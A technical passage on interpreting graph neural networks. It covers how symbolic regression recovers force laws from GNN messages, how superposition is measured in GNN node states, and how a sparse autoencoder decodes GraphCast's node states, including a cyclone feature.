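- Standard: messages with 100 components and no constraint.
- Bottleneck: messages with two components in two dimensions and three in three.
- L1: 100 components, with a penalty on the sum of their absolute values, which pushes unneeded components to zero.
- KL: 100 components, each a random draw from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the network sets, with a penalty (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) for departing from mean 0 and variance 1. An unused component becomes pure noise.

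If we ignore mass and assume that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, we can expect forces in the bottleneck. With one neighbour, the second MLP, $\phi$, must turn the message $e_1$ into the force $f_1$. With two, it must turn $e_1 + e_2$ into $f_1 + f_2$, so $\phi(e_1 + e_2) = \phi(e_1) + \phi(e_2)$, which makes $\phi$ linear. If messages and forces have the same number of components and $\phi$ is invertible, every message is a fixed matrix times the true force. Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) first sketched this argument in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* and called it non-rigorous.

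To test this, Cranmer and colleagues took the two or three message components that varied most (for KL, those furthest from pure noise) and fitted each as a linear combination of the true force components. The table gives the $R^2$ of the fit, which is the share of the variation in the messages that the forces explain.

| Force and dimensions | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
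| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| $1/r$, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| $1/r$, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| $1/r^2$, 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| $1/r^2$, 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

For the $1/r$ force in two dimensions, the fit goes from zero to perfect while the test error hardly changes (0.077 for standard, 0.069 for the bottleneck and 0.079 for L1). Models that learn the same task about equally well can therefore have readable or unreadable messages, depending on message width and penalty. KL is a less clean comparison because its test error is much higher, at 3.5.

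Cranmer and colleagues describe L1 as giving the highest correlations, but in the table it beats the bottleneck only on springs in three dimensions, and it fails completely on charges. They don't explain this failure, and poor prediction can't be the reason, since L1's errors on charges were close to those of the bottleneck (52 against 50 in two dimensions, 0.94 against 0.99 in three).

The standard messages may still contain the force despite the $R^2$ of 0.000, and a probe on all 100 components might find it. The fit covers only the most variable components, and it measures how well forces predict messages, not the reverse. If $\phi$ is a linear map from 100 components to two, it ignores at least 98 directions, so the messages can vary in those directions without affecting the prediction.

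A wide network may also not compute forces in its messages. It could "cheat", as described in the 2019 experiment, by copying the sender's properties into the message and using the second MLP to work out the forces from the sum. This can work for the number of particles used in training but fail when that number changes. In a test on the $1/r^2$ force in three dimensions, networks with more than three message components became much less accurate as the number of particles grew, while those with two or three lost less accuracy.

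### From messages to a formula

Unlike a linear fit, symbolic regression doesn't require knowing the force already. It searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of outputs from their inputs. Cranmer and colleagues recorded 5,000 values of the most variable message component, together with the masses, charges, displacements and distance of the two particles. They gave these to eureqa, a program that recombines and mutates formulas at random and keeps the accurate, simple ones. It returns the best formula at each level of complexity, which is roughly the number of symbols in the formula. They chose the formula at which the logarithm of the error fell most steeply per added unit of complexity.

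For the $1/r$ force in two dimensions with the bottleneck, the error was 2.48 at complexity 14 and 0.47 at complexity 16, and going up to 22 only brought it down to 0.38. The rule therefore picks the formula at 16:

$$\frac{4.59\, m_2 \Delta y - 15.5\, m_2 \Delta x}{r^2}$$

Here $m_2$ is the mass of the sending particle, and $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the displacements. The true pull has components proportional to $m_2 \Delta x / r^2$ and $m_2 \Delta y / r^2$, so this message is the pull measured along a line about 16.5 degrees from the x-axis. An L1 penalty wouldn't align the message components with the axes, because forces in these simulations point in all directions equally often and rotating them leaves the average penalty unchanged. The penalty can still drive surplus components to zero.

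The network is essential to the search. When Cranmer and colleagues ran Eureqa on the raw data for all the particles, it returned meaningless equations. If the message and the update each have a billion candidate formulas, a joint search has $10^{18}$ combinations. A trained network lets one search for each formula separately.

Symbolic regression recovered the law in all eight bottleneck cases, six of the L1 cases (all but charges), four of the KL cases and none of the standard ones. A typical failure, from a standard network on the $1/r$ force in three dimensions, was a formula that switched between two constants depending on the sign of $\Delta z$. The outcome also depends on the search. For springs in three dimensions with KL, one search returned $0.57 \Delta y + 0.32 \Delta z$, which doesn't contain the distance, but the same case is a success in the results compiled with another program,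 PySR.

Cranmer and colleagues also trained a network in which the charges were readable. Each message is a single number, the energy of a pair, and the network derives the motion from the total energy. A single number cannot be rotated, and the search found the correct form, $q_1 q_2 / r$ times a constant, plus terms that don't affect the motion.

### SymTorch and the receiver's mass

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) turns the method into a software package. It wraps any part of a PyTorch network, records that part's inputs and outputs, runs PySR on them, and can replace the part with the resulting formula. The rest of the network can then continue training.

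Tan and colleagues repeated the particle experiment in two dimensions with four force laws and added pruning as a fifth set-up. During training, the network gradually switches off the message components that vary least, until the number left equals the number of dimensions in the system. They present this as a way to avoid having to know the number of dimensions beforehand, but they do not explain how to choose when to stop pruning for an unknown system.

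Pruning and the bottleneck gave the right form for all eight message components, two per force law. L1 gave six, and standard and KL gave four each. The standard networks were therefore partly readable this time, but the scoring was generous. On springs, both standard components counted as correct even though they contained only $\Delta y$, which leaves out half of the force. In two dimensions, KL had succeeded on $1/r$ and failed on $1/r^2$ in 2020, but this time it did the reverse. Only the bottleneck worked throughout in both experiments.

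Tan and colleagues also noticed that the formulas for $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ lacked the mass of the receiving particle, so those messages were accelerations rather than forces. Both MLPs receive that mass as input, so either can divide by it. This extends the freedom derived above. All messages in one sum have the same receiver, so $R$ can depend on the receiver's features and still cancel. This freedom might contribute to the poor L1 fits on charges, if the messages left out the receiver's charge and the second MLP supplied it. But a formula search should then have found that simpler law, and the 2020 search did not.

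The network's design can remove this freedom. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a GNN on 30 years of positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) without giving it their masses. In place of a second MLP, the network divides the summed message by one learned number per body. The message then has to be a force and the number a mass, up to a common scale, because doubling every force and every mass leaves the output unchanged. Lemos and colleagues set the scale by fixing the Sun's number at 1. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law of gravitation, but Newton's second and third laws were already part of the architecture.

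### Beyond known physical laws

*Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) credits the recovery of physical laws to a sparsity constraint together with the "inherent interpretability" of messages as forces. The $R^2$ values in the table indicate that the constraint mattered more, because the standard networks had the same architecture but no $R^2$ above 0.04.

Similar methods have worked on other equations of physics. In *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025), symbolic regression on a GNN trained on the heat equation recovered a standard numerical scheme exactly. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) restricts messages to one or two components for the same reason as the bottleneck. These cases are favourable because the quantity of interest is low-dimensional and has a short formula. Forces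 also add up in the same way as the messages.

Rotation complicates a formula more when the law is not a simple sum. Tan and colleagues hid the Lorenz system, three short equations with chaotic solutions, inside ten-dimensional data, and trained a network to find three coordinates and the equations that govern them. The resulting equations were long and looked nothing like Lorenz's, but after a linear change of coordinates, their solutions traced the familiar two-lobed shape. An arbitrary direction added one term to the formula for the $1/r$ force. Here, the arbitrary coordinates mixed all three equations, so no short formulas existed in the coordinates where the search took place.

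The answer is harder to check when the law is unknown. Cranmer and colleagues trained a GNN with L1 to predict how much excess matter surrounds a clump of dark matter from its neighbouring clumps. Only one of the 100 message components carried information, and the resulting formula had an error of 0.088, against 0.121 for one designed by hand. They then repeated the procedure without the densest 20% of the clumps and tested on those. The network's error rose from 0.063 in training to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula's smaller increase in error is useful for cosmology, but it also means that the formula doesn't accurately describe what the network computes outside the training data.

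A model can predict accurately without having learned a physical law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted positions well, but the force law implied by its outputs was nonsensical and changed with the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes such failures to missing constraints. It reports that transformers learned a Newtonian model, based on forces, with short contexts and a Keplerian model, based on the geometry of the orbit, with long ones.

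A constraint in training can also make a computation readable outside physics, as with the penalty on non-zero weights that Nerem and colleagues used for shortest paths. Limiting messages to two or three components is harder to apply elsewhere, because that choice depended on knowing how many numbers describe a force. For most tasks nobody knows the corresponding number, and if a message must carry more quantities than it has components, no choice of $R$ can give each quantity its own coordinate.

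## Superposition: several features sharing directions in a node state

A state of two numbers has room for only two perpendicular directions. If it has to represent three properties, some of their directions must overlap, and no change of coordinates can make all three perpendicular. This overlap is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks built for the purpose. In a GNN, it can occur in every node's state.

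### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a node state has two coordinates and the features are the atom types carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. Spacing the directions evenly, 120 degrees apart, gives

$$w_C = (1,\ 0), \quad w_N = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad w_O = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The state is the sum of the directions of the features present. A simple probe reads each feature by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction.

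| Features present | State | Carbon reading | Nitrogen reading | Oxygen reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Carbon, nitrogen | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only carbon is present, the other two readings should be 0 but are −0.5, an error called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to show that a ReLU after the probe removes the negative readings, so the readings are exact when only one feature is present. When two are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. All three together produce the same state as none, so no decoder can tell those two cases apart.

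Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features through a narrow layer and reconstruct it. Triangles like this one, along with opposite pairs and pentagons, appeared only when the features were sparse, meaning each was rarely present. With dense features, the networks kept only the most important ones, as many as the layer had dimensions, and dropped the rest.

Superposition can also make a linear probe miss a feature. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share a single dimension in opposite directions, giving the state $f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is either 0 or 1. The best linear probe explains only half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. A decoder with a ReLU becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer, because it fails only when both are present.

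Overlap can sometimes help a network reconstruct features. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained similar networks on data showing which words occur together in Wikipedia passages. The direction for "December" overlapped with the one for "Christmas", and because the two words often occur together, the interference helped to reconstruct both.

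### How aggregation adds pressure

Superposition works best when few features are present at once, but aggregation brings many together. Suppose every atom sends its neighbours the direction for its own type, and each neighbour sums what it receives. Each message is readable on its own because an atom has only one type. But an atom bonded to one carbon, one nitrogen and one oxygen receives $w_C + w_N + w_O = (0, 0)$, the same as an atom with no neighbours. Taking the maximum of each coordinate instead of the sum gives (1, 0.87), but the result is the same without the oxygen.

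A wider state would help. In the toy models of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the width needed to represent all $n$ features grows roughly as $E \log(n/E)$, where $E$ is the average number present at once. With 1,000 possible features, an increase from 10 present to 40, as might happen when four neighbours with different features send messages, multiplies the required width by about 2.8. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that reading the features back with one fixed linear map requires more width, which must grow almost with the square of the number present.

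Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, start from this pressure and look for superposition in trained GNNs. They vary the width, pooling and architecture but not the number of neighbours, so the link between aggregation and superposition remains theoretical.

### Three measures of overlap

Measuring overlap requires a direction for each feature. For properties of a node, such as "has type 5", Pertl and colleagues trained a linear probe on the node states and used its weight vector. For each class of whole graphs, they used the centroid, which is the average of the pooled vectors of all graphs belonging to that class alone. They left out features that the network had not learned well enough.

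The $k$ remaining directions form the rows of a matrix $C$. Its singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how far the rows together extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes.

The effective rank estimates how many axes the directions really use:

$$\mathrm{EffRank}(C) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If $r$ singular values are equal and the others are zero, it is exactly $r$. If a few are much larger than the rest, it is lower than the ordinary rank.

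The superposition index is the number of features per effective axis, $\mathrm{SI} = k / \mathrm{EffRank}(C)$. A value of 1 means there are as many effective axes as features.

The Welch-normalised overlap (WNO) measures how well the directions are spread out within the space they use. Let $r$ be the effective rank rounded up, and $q$ the average squared cosine between pairs of directions. Random directions in $r$ dimensions would give $1/r$ on average. The lowest possible value is the Welch bound, $b = \max\big(0, \frac{k-r}{r(k-1)}\big)$. Then

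$$\mathrm{WNO} = \frac{q - b}{1/r - b}$$

A value of 0 is the best possible packing, 1 is what random directions would give, and anything above 1 is worse than random.

The triangle has two equal singular values, so its effective rank is 2 and its SI is 1.5. Each pair has a cosine of −0.5, so $q$ is 0.25, which equals the Welch bound, and WNO is 0. If carbon and nitrogen instead shared a direction perpendicular to oxygen's, they would be indistinguishable, but SI would barely change, from 1.50 to 1.52. WNO would rise to 0.33.

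Rotating the space changes none of these measures, but stretching or shearing it does. As the previous section showed, if the steps just before and after a state are linear, the network's weights can be adjusted to compensate for any invertible change of coordinates. The overlap between directions in that state can therefore be partly arbitrary, provided there are no more directions than dimensions.

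### Three phases as width grows

The first dataset, PAIRWISE, consists of chains of 20 nodes. Each node has a 10% chance of having no type and otherwise has one of 16 types. A chain belongs to class $t$ if two adjacent nodes both have type $t$, and chains average about one such match. Because every chain has the same shape, differences in graph structure cannot cause the overlap. Pertl and colleagues trained two-layer GCNs, GINs and GATs with mean pooling, varied the width $d$ of the second layer, and repeated each setting with 16 random seeds. They measured class centroids in the pooled vectors and probed the final node states for two properties per type, "is type $t$" and "is next to type $t$".

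In all three architectures, overlap went through three phases as $d$ grew:

1. SI and WNO fell, as the extra dimensions allowed existing features to spread out.
2. Near $d = 16$, where the width matches the number of classes, both rose again.
3. Beyond that, both fell.

Pertl and colleagues attribute the rise to competition between spreading out old features and forming new ones. Around $d = 16$, most of the new capacity goes into forming features. The peak usually came where the number of learned features stopped growing and the test loss levelled off. But their method of selecting features may exaggerate the peak. The calculation includes a feature only once the network has learned it moderately well, so a wider network can have a higher SI because more features are included, even if none of the earlier ones changed direction.

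At large widths, the class centroids came close to perfect packing, while the node properties often overlapped about as much as random directions, or more. Much of this difference arises because the training loss depends only on the answer for the whole graph, so node states can share directions as long as the pooled vector still separates the classes by sign or size. In the GINs, for example, the MLP after the aggregation tended to send many types along one shared axis, with small differences that the readout could use. There are also more node properties to represent (32) than classes (16).

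The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Pertl and colleagues processed the two levels differently. Before computing WNO, they subtracted the average over all classes from the centroids and removed the largest remaining shared direction. They did neither for the node probes. Any component common to all the probes therefore adds to the overlap at the node level only.

### Rings that overlap despite spare width

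The second dataset, CONJUNCTION, tests overlap caused by graph structure. Its graphs contain rings of three, four, five or six nodes. One node in each ring, the anchor, connects to the rest of the graph through short paths, while the other ring nodes connect only to their two ring neighbours. Each node's only input is its number of neighbours. Label A requires a triangle and a hexagon, and label B requires a square and a pentagon. Pertl and colleagues trained three-layer networks with states of 16 numbers, using 250 seeds per architecture. They probed each node state for the kind of ring the node belongs to, and each pooled vector for the kinds of ring in the graph.

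Four features fit easily into 16 dimensions, so SI could be 1 and WNO could be 0. But node-level overlap was typically worse than random, even in many networks with high accuracy. The table gives the share of runs in which directions for different rings were nearly parallel (absolute cosine above 0.9).

| Network and pooling | Node states: at least one pair | Node states: all pairs | Graph vectors: at least one pair |
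|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, mean | 87.8% | 15.1% | 44.9% |
| GCN, max | 78.8% | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| GIN, mean | 44.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| GIN, max | 41.2% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| GAT, mean | 64.1% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GAT, max | 63.0% | 0.7% | 12.2% |

The pairs that aligned most often were triangle with square and pentagon with hexagon. Pertl and colleagues explain this through closed walks, which are walks along the edges that end where they began. Without its nonlinearities, a network of $L$ layers computes

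$$H = \sum_{k=0}^{L} \tilde{A}^k X\, \Theta_k$$

where $\tilde{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, $X$ the input features and $\Theta_k$ learned weights. The matrix $\tilde{A}^k$ summarises all walks of $k$ steps, and its diagonal the closed ones. Detectors for nearby ring sizes reuse many of the same short closed walks. Counted on a ring by itself, for instance, a node has eight closed walks of four steps on a square and six on a triangle, pentagon or hexagon. Those six only go back and forth, so they exist on every ring, and the square adds just two that go all the way round.

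This is a plausible reason for shared directions, but the formula only loosely matches the experiment. With three layers, $k$ stops at 3, so the sum contains no closed walk around a square, pentagon or hexagon. Each node also has only one input feature, so its state depends on four numbers, one for each $k$ from 0 to 3. Without nonlinearities, the node states could therefore not use most of the 16 dimensions to separate features.

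Colour refinement explains more directly why the pentagon and hexagon directions are similar. A three-step walk around a pentagon from the anchor or either of its ring neighbours passes through nodes with the same neighbour counts as the matching walk around a hexagon. If the rest of the graph also looks the same from these three of the pentagon's five nodes, they have the same states after three layers as their counterparts in the hexagon, whatever the weights. The "pentagon" and "hexagon" probes must then give high scores to many of the same states, which makes their directions more similar. More width would not help, but five layers would be enough to tell the two rings apart.

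The overlap on CONJUNCTION differs from the packing in the toy models. Elhage and colleagues reserve "superposition" for representing more features than there are dimensions, while Pertl and colleagues use it for any sharing of directions. Each node in these graphs lies on at most one ring, so no two of the four ring features occur together at a node. When mutually exclusive features have to share dimensions, the toy models place them in opposite directions. The pentagon and hexagon features mostly point the same way, so their shared direction more likely reflects similar evidence than a shortage of dimensions.

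Pooling rearranges the feature directions. In GINs with mean pooling, the graph-level directions for triangles and hexagons aligned, while those for squares and pentagons were opposed. Pertl and colleagues suggest that this arrangement helps the network reject graphs with only one of the two rings a label needs. The dataset may also contribute to the alignment between triangles and hexagons. Given how the graphs were sampled, 80% of graphs with a hexagon also have a triangle, compared with a third of graphs without a hexagon, so a probe for either ring can use evidence of the other. But squares and pentagons occur together just as often, so co-occurrence can't explain why their directions are opposed.

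### Why sharper pooling favours coordinate axes

Mean pooling, like summing messages, has no preferred coordinates, while taking a maximum does. To study the cases in between, Pertl and colleagues used a power mean with a parameter $p$. This raises the size of each value to the power $p$ while keeping its sign, averages the results, and then takes the $p$-th root of the average's size, again keeping the sign. With $p = 1$ it is the ordinary mean, and as $p$ grows it approaches the value with the largest absolute value.

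They scored axis alignment by dividing the largest absolute coordinate of each feature direction by the direction's length. A direction along one axis scores 1. The minimum score in $d$ dimensions is $1/\sqrt{d}$, reached only when all coordinates have the same absolute value. They mistakenly give this minimum as the score of a random direction. In ten dimensions the minimum is 0.32, but random directions average about 0.6, so a score of 0.6 there would not indicate alignment.

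On PAIRWISE, alignment rose as $p$ increased above 1, whether the second layer had 10 or 22 numbers. Changing the final pooling most clearly affected the graph vectors. Using the power mean inside the last message-passing layer also aligned the node states and reduced their number of features per axis. In the narrow networks, alignment sometimes dropped again above $p = 2$, where training was less stable.

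Noise is one reason for the effect. Suppose a feature has length 1 in four dimensions, and the largest value from irrelevant nodes is 0.6 in each coordinate. If the feature lies along the first axis, as (1, 0, 0, 0), max pooling gives (1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and the feature is still visible. If it is spread out as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), max pooling gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6), the same result as noise alone. In simulations with 2 to 20 dimensions, Pertl and colleagues found the same advantage for vectors along an axis.

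The gradients during training have a similar effect. Under the power mean, the gradient reaching node $i$ in a given coordinate is proportional to $|x_i|^{p-1}$, where $x_i$ is the node's value in that coordinate. With $p = 1$, all nodes receive the same gradient. With $p = 4$, a node with the value 2 receives eight times as much as a node with the value 1, so coordinates that are already large change the most.

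Max pooling should also discourage two rings from sharing one coordinate, because the larger signal would hide the smaller and the network could not detect whether both are present. The CONJUNCTION figures clearly support this only for GCNs, where nearly parallel pairs became less common in both the node states and the graph vectors. In GINs and GATs, the share of such pairs fell at the node level by 3.2 and 1.1 percentage points, which chance could easily produce with 250 runs. At the graph level the share rose in both, from 1.1% to 9.2% in GINs. Sharper pooling may make coordinates easier to label, but it does not reliably separate the features.

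### Graph vectors with too few dimensions

Pertl and colleagues measured how many dimensions the pooled vectors used in PAIRWISE runs. They stacked the pooled vectors of all graphs into a matrix and counted the singular values that were at least a ten-thousandth of the largest. In some runs this count, the numerical rank, rose during training to 16, the full width of the layer. In others it stayed lower, sometimes far below the number of learned classes. When the rank is below the number of learned classes, the class centroids must overlap, because they are averages of the pooled vectors and cannot span more dimensions than those vectors do.

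Such networks can still be accurate because, even in two dimensions, any number of classes can be arranged around a circle so that each has a straight line separating it from all the others.

Pertl and colleagues offer two reasons why training gets stuck there. One is the final ReLU, which sets a coordinate to zero if it is negative for every graph, so that dimension is lost. The ReLU also blocks the gradient for that coordinate, which makes the dimension hard to recover. Low rank was more common in GINs, which have a ReLU after the final aggregation, than in GCNs, which don't. In a test with 15 GIN runs, replacing the final ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through, left far fewer dead coordinates.

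The other reason is the loss, which is lower when classes are more than 90 degrees apart, because a graph of one class then scores low on the others. Consider three classes in a plane at 120 degrees, with dot products of −0.5. If one of them tilts 30 degrees out of the plane into an unused dimension, its dot products with the other two weaken to −0.43 and the loss rises slightly. Using the new dimension lowers the loss overall only if the gain in accuracy outweighs this rise. This would explain why small singular values sometimes spiked during training and then fell back. The effect depends on the classes all being able to sit more than 90 degrees apart, which is possible for at most $r + 1$ directions in $r$ dimensions.

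Pertl and colleagues also report more collapse in narrower layers and with more classes, but their definition partly guarantees this. They call a run collapsed when its rank is below the number of learned classes, so a run with a 10-dimensional layer and 16 learned classes counts as collapsed even if it uses all 10 dimensions. They compare collapse to oversmoothing, in which the nodes of one graph become alike as layers are added. Collapse instead confines the vectors of different graphs to a small subspace, and it can happen with only two layers.

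### From probe directions to features

All the node-level results depend on treating a probe's weight vector as the direction of a feature, but the two can differ. A probe that reads one feature exactly must have a weight vector orthogonal to the directions of the other features, so its weights depend on those directions too. Suppose three features have directions with a cosine of 0.6 between the first and second, 0.6 between the second and third, and 0 between the first and third. In the space they span, the exact probes for the first and third features have a cosine of 0.56, although the directions of those two features are orthogonal.

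Pertl and colleagues also accepted weak probes, requiring only an AUC of at least 0.60. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, so a probe near the threshold barely detects its feature, and its direction may be mostly noise.

The study also includes no interventions on node states, so it does not show that the networks use the properties it probes for. This matters particularly for PAIRWISE, where the network must detect that two conditions hold together. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that a linear map can read whether any given pair of inputs is active from suitable random networks with one hidden layer, without any training. SI also depends on the investigator's list of features. If a node state on CONJUNCTION also represents the distance to the anchor, which would help identify rings, the true number of features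 per axis is higher than reported.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, avoid a fixed list of features by training a sparse autoencoder on the states and estimating the number of features from how its activity is distributed, so the estimate depends on how well the autoencoder has found the features. In compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks, they found that the number of effective features did not exceed the number of neurons, probably because the inputs were not sparse. A GNN trained on shortest paths may likewise have little need for superposition, since Bellman-Ford keeps only one number per node. Superposition is more useful to networks that take in many sparse properties at every node, but chains of 20 nodes and graphs made of small rings are a poor guide to how much such networks use it.

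## Sparse dictionaries: decoding the node states of a weather model

Pertl and colleagues had to choose a list of features before they could measure overlap. Training a sparse autoencoder instead produces a list of directions from unlabeled node states, and an investigator then works out what each direction represents. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied this method to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's GNN for global weather forecasting.

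### Encode, select, decode

A top-$k$ sparse autoencoder takes in one state $v$ at a time and works in three steps:

1. Encode: subtract a learned offset $b$ from the state and multiply by a learned matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$. This gives one score for every entry in the dictionary, which has many more entries than the state has numbers.
2. Select: keep the $k$ largest scores and set the rest to zero. The result, $\alpha$, holds the activations of the entries.
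3. Decode: multiply each activation by its entry's direction, which is a column of a second matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, then add up the results and put the offset back.

$$\alpha = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\alpha + b$$

Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to bring $\hat{v}$ close to $v$.

The three overlapping atom directions from the previous section can serve as a small dictionary. Suppose the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, with no offset. The carbon state (1, 0) gets scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With $k = 1$, the autoencoder keeps only the carbon score, and decoding returns (1, 0) exactly. The state for carbon and nitrogen together, (0.5, 0.87), gets scores of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. With $k = 1$, the autoencoder loses one of the two atoms. With $k = 2$, it selects the right pair but returns a vector half as long as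 the state.

MacMillan and Ouellette tried values of $k$ from 16 to 256 and dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 entries. A larger $k$ gave better reconstructions but less sparse descriptions. Most of their results come from a dictionary of 4,096 entries with 32 active at a time. Some entries never reach the top $k$ and so never improve. To deal with these dead entries, they added a second training term that makes unused entries reconstruct the remaining error. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) found that 44.5% of the entries in an ordinary sparse autoencoder for a weather transformer were dead.

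### One dictionary for 40,962 nodes

GraphCast takes in the state of the atmosphere at two times six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. It first transfers the data from a latitude-longitude grid to a mesh of 40,962 nodes, then runs 16 message-passing layers on the mesh and transfers the result back. Every node state holds 512 numbers, and so does every edge state $e$. A layer updates node $i$ by

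$$v_i' = v_i + \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{node}}\Big(v_i,\ \sum_{j \in N(i)} \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{edge}}(e_{ji},\, v_j,\, v_i)\Big)$$

Within a layer, both MLPs have the same weights across the globe, so a direction in the state enters the next layer's computation in the same way over the Atlantic as over the Pacific. One dictionary can therefore work for all the nodes, but it may not work for all the layers, since each layer has its own weights.

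Sharing also multiplies the training data, because every snapshot of the atmosphere supplies 40,962 examples. MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast on 40 years of six-hourly snapshots, which gave 2.39 billion node states per layer. They focused on layer 8, halfway through.

### The cyclone feature

GraphCast can't be compared with a known algorithm, as a shortest-path network can with Bellman-Ford, but it can be compared with records of where storms were. MacMillan and Ouellette transferred maps of tropical cyclones from 2019 to 2021 onto the mesh and trained a separate probe on each dictionary entry to predict whether a node lay inside a cyclone. They scored the probes by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged nodes that are in a cyclone) and recall (the share of cyclone nodes that are flagged). The best entry, number 3243, scored 0.48, while the best single neuron (one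 of the 512 numbers in the state) scored 0.01.

The gap is real, but the comparison somewhat favors the dictionary. Only about one node in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, and the training loss gave the few cyclone nodes as much total weight as all the others. A probe trained this way produces many false alarms. If it wrongly flags just 1% of ordinary nodes, its F1 cannot exceed 0.02, even if it catches every storm. Probes on single neurons are prone to this because a neuron has some value at every node, while a dictionary entry is exactly zero at most nodes. The poor result for neurons is also unsurprising because no activation function acts directly on GraphCast's node states to favor individual coordinates. A linear probe on all 512 numbers would be a stronger baseline than any single neuron.

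The advantage was much smaller for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. A single neuron scored 0.30 on these, comparable to the dictionaries' scores, perhaps because the bands closely follow the amount of water vapour. No entry in any dictionary scored above 0.1 for blocking events, in which a stationary high-pressure system obstructs the usual flow of air.

The entries also depend on the training run. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five dictionaries with different random seeds at each of the 16 layers. At layer 8, the best cyclone entry's typical F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 under a somewhat different scoring method. Its lead over the second-best entry ranged from large in one run to almost nothing in another. The entry numbers are arbitrary too. Entry 1710 follows Arctic sea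 ice in MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionary but is the second-best cyclone entry in one of Liu and colleagues' dictionaries.

Some patterns did recur across the runs. Several entries related to a cyclone's position, and some of them also matched the shape of its pressure field. So "the cyclone feature" is a convenient name for one entry in one dictionary, and a claim about GraphCast itself needs to hold across several dictionaries.

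### Sea ice and an untrained network

Two entries in MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionary rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers it from other variables, though they note that they show only a correlation. GraphCast does receive temperatures, positions and the time of year, and an entry that responded to cold polar seas would produce much the same seasonal curve. A stricter test would compare the entries with sea ice extent after removing the average seasonal cycle from both.

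Some regularities come from the weather data and would appear in any network. To find them, MacMillan and Ouellette trained another dictionary on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its entries also had daily and seasonal rhythms, so these rhythms are not evidence of learning. The random network's most active entries mainly marked particular regions of the globe, while the trained network's looked more like weather patterns. This comparison was by eye, and a cyclone score for the random network would be more informative.

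Stepurko and Laulainen (2026) quantified the same kind of control in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*. They probed two networks that predict energies and forces in materials, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, for nine properties of up to 154,875 crystals. Compared with random weights, training raised the $R^2$ for the band gap, an electronic property, by 0.27 to 0.30, but raised it for density by only 0.03 to 0.06. Decoding density from a trained network is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned.

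### Strengthening and weakening a storm

MacMillan and Ouellette tested whether GraphCast uses the cyclone feature by changing the feature's activation during a forecast of Hurricane Ida in 2021. At layer 8, they split every node state into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. They multiplied the activation of entry 3243 by $1 + \gamma$, decoded, and added the error back unchanged so that flaws in the reconstruction would not affect the forecast. They did this at each of 40 six-hour steps, with $\gamma$ between −0.5 and 0.5.

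Raising the activation strengthened the winds and lowered the central pressure, and reducing it weakened the storm. The largest increase made the storm grow without limit, but at the other settings Ida roughly kept its track and died out over land. For moderate changes, the wind speed and the pressure gradient around the eye also stayed in the balance that physics requires. The other cyclones tested responded similarly.

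The direction therefore affects the forecast, but this is weaker evidence that GraphCast has a distinct concept of a cyclone. MacMillan and Ouellette note that such a feature might only detect strong rotation in the air, and amplifying rotation would also strengthen a hurricane. They leave open whether the physical balance comes from later layers correcting the altered states.

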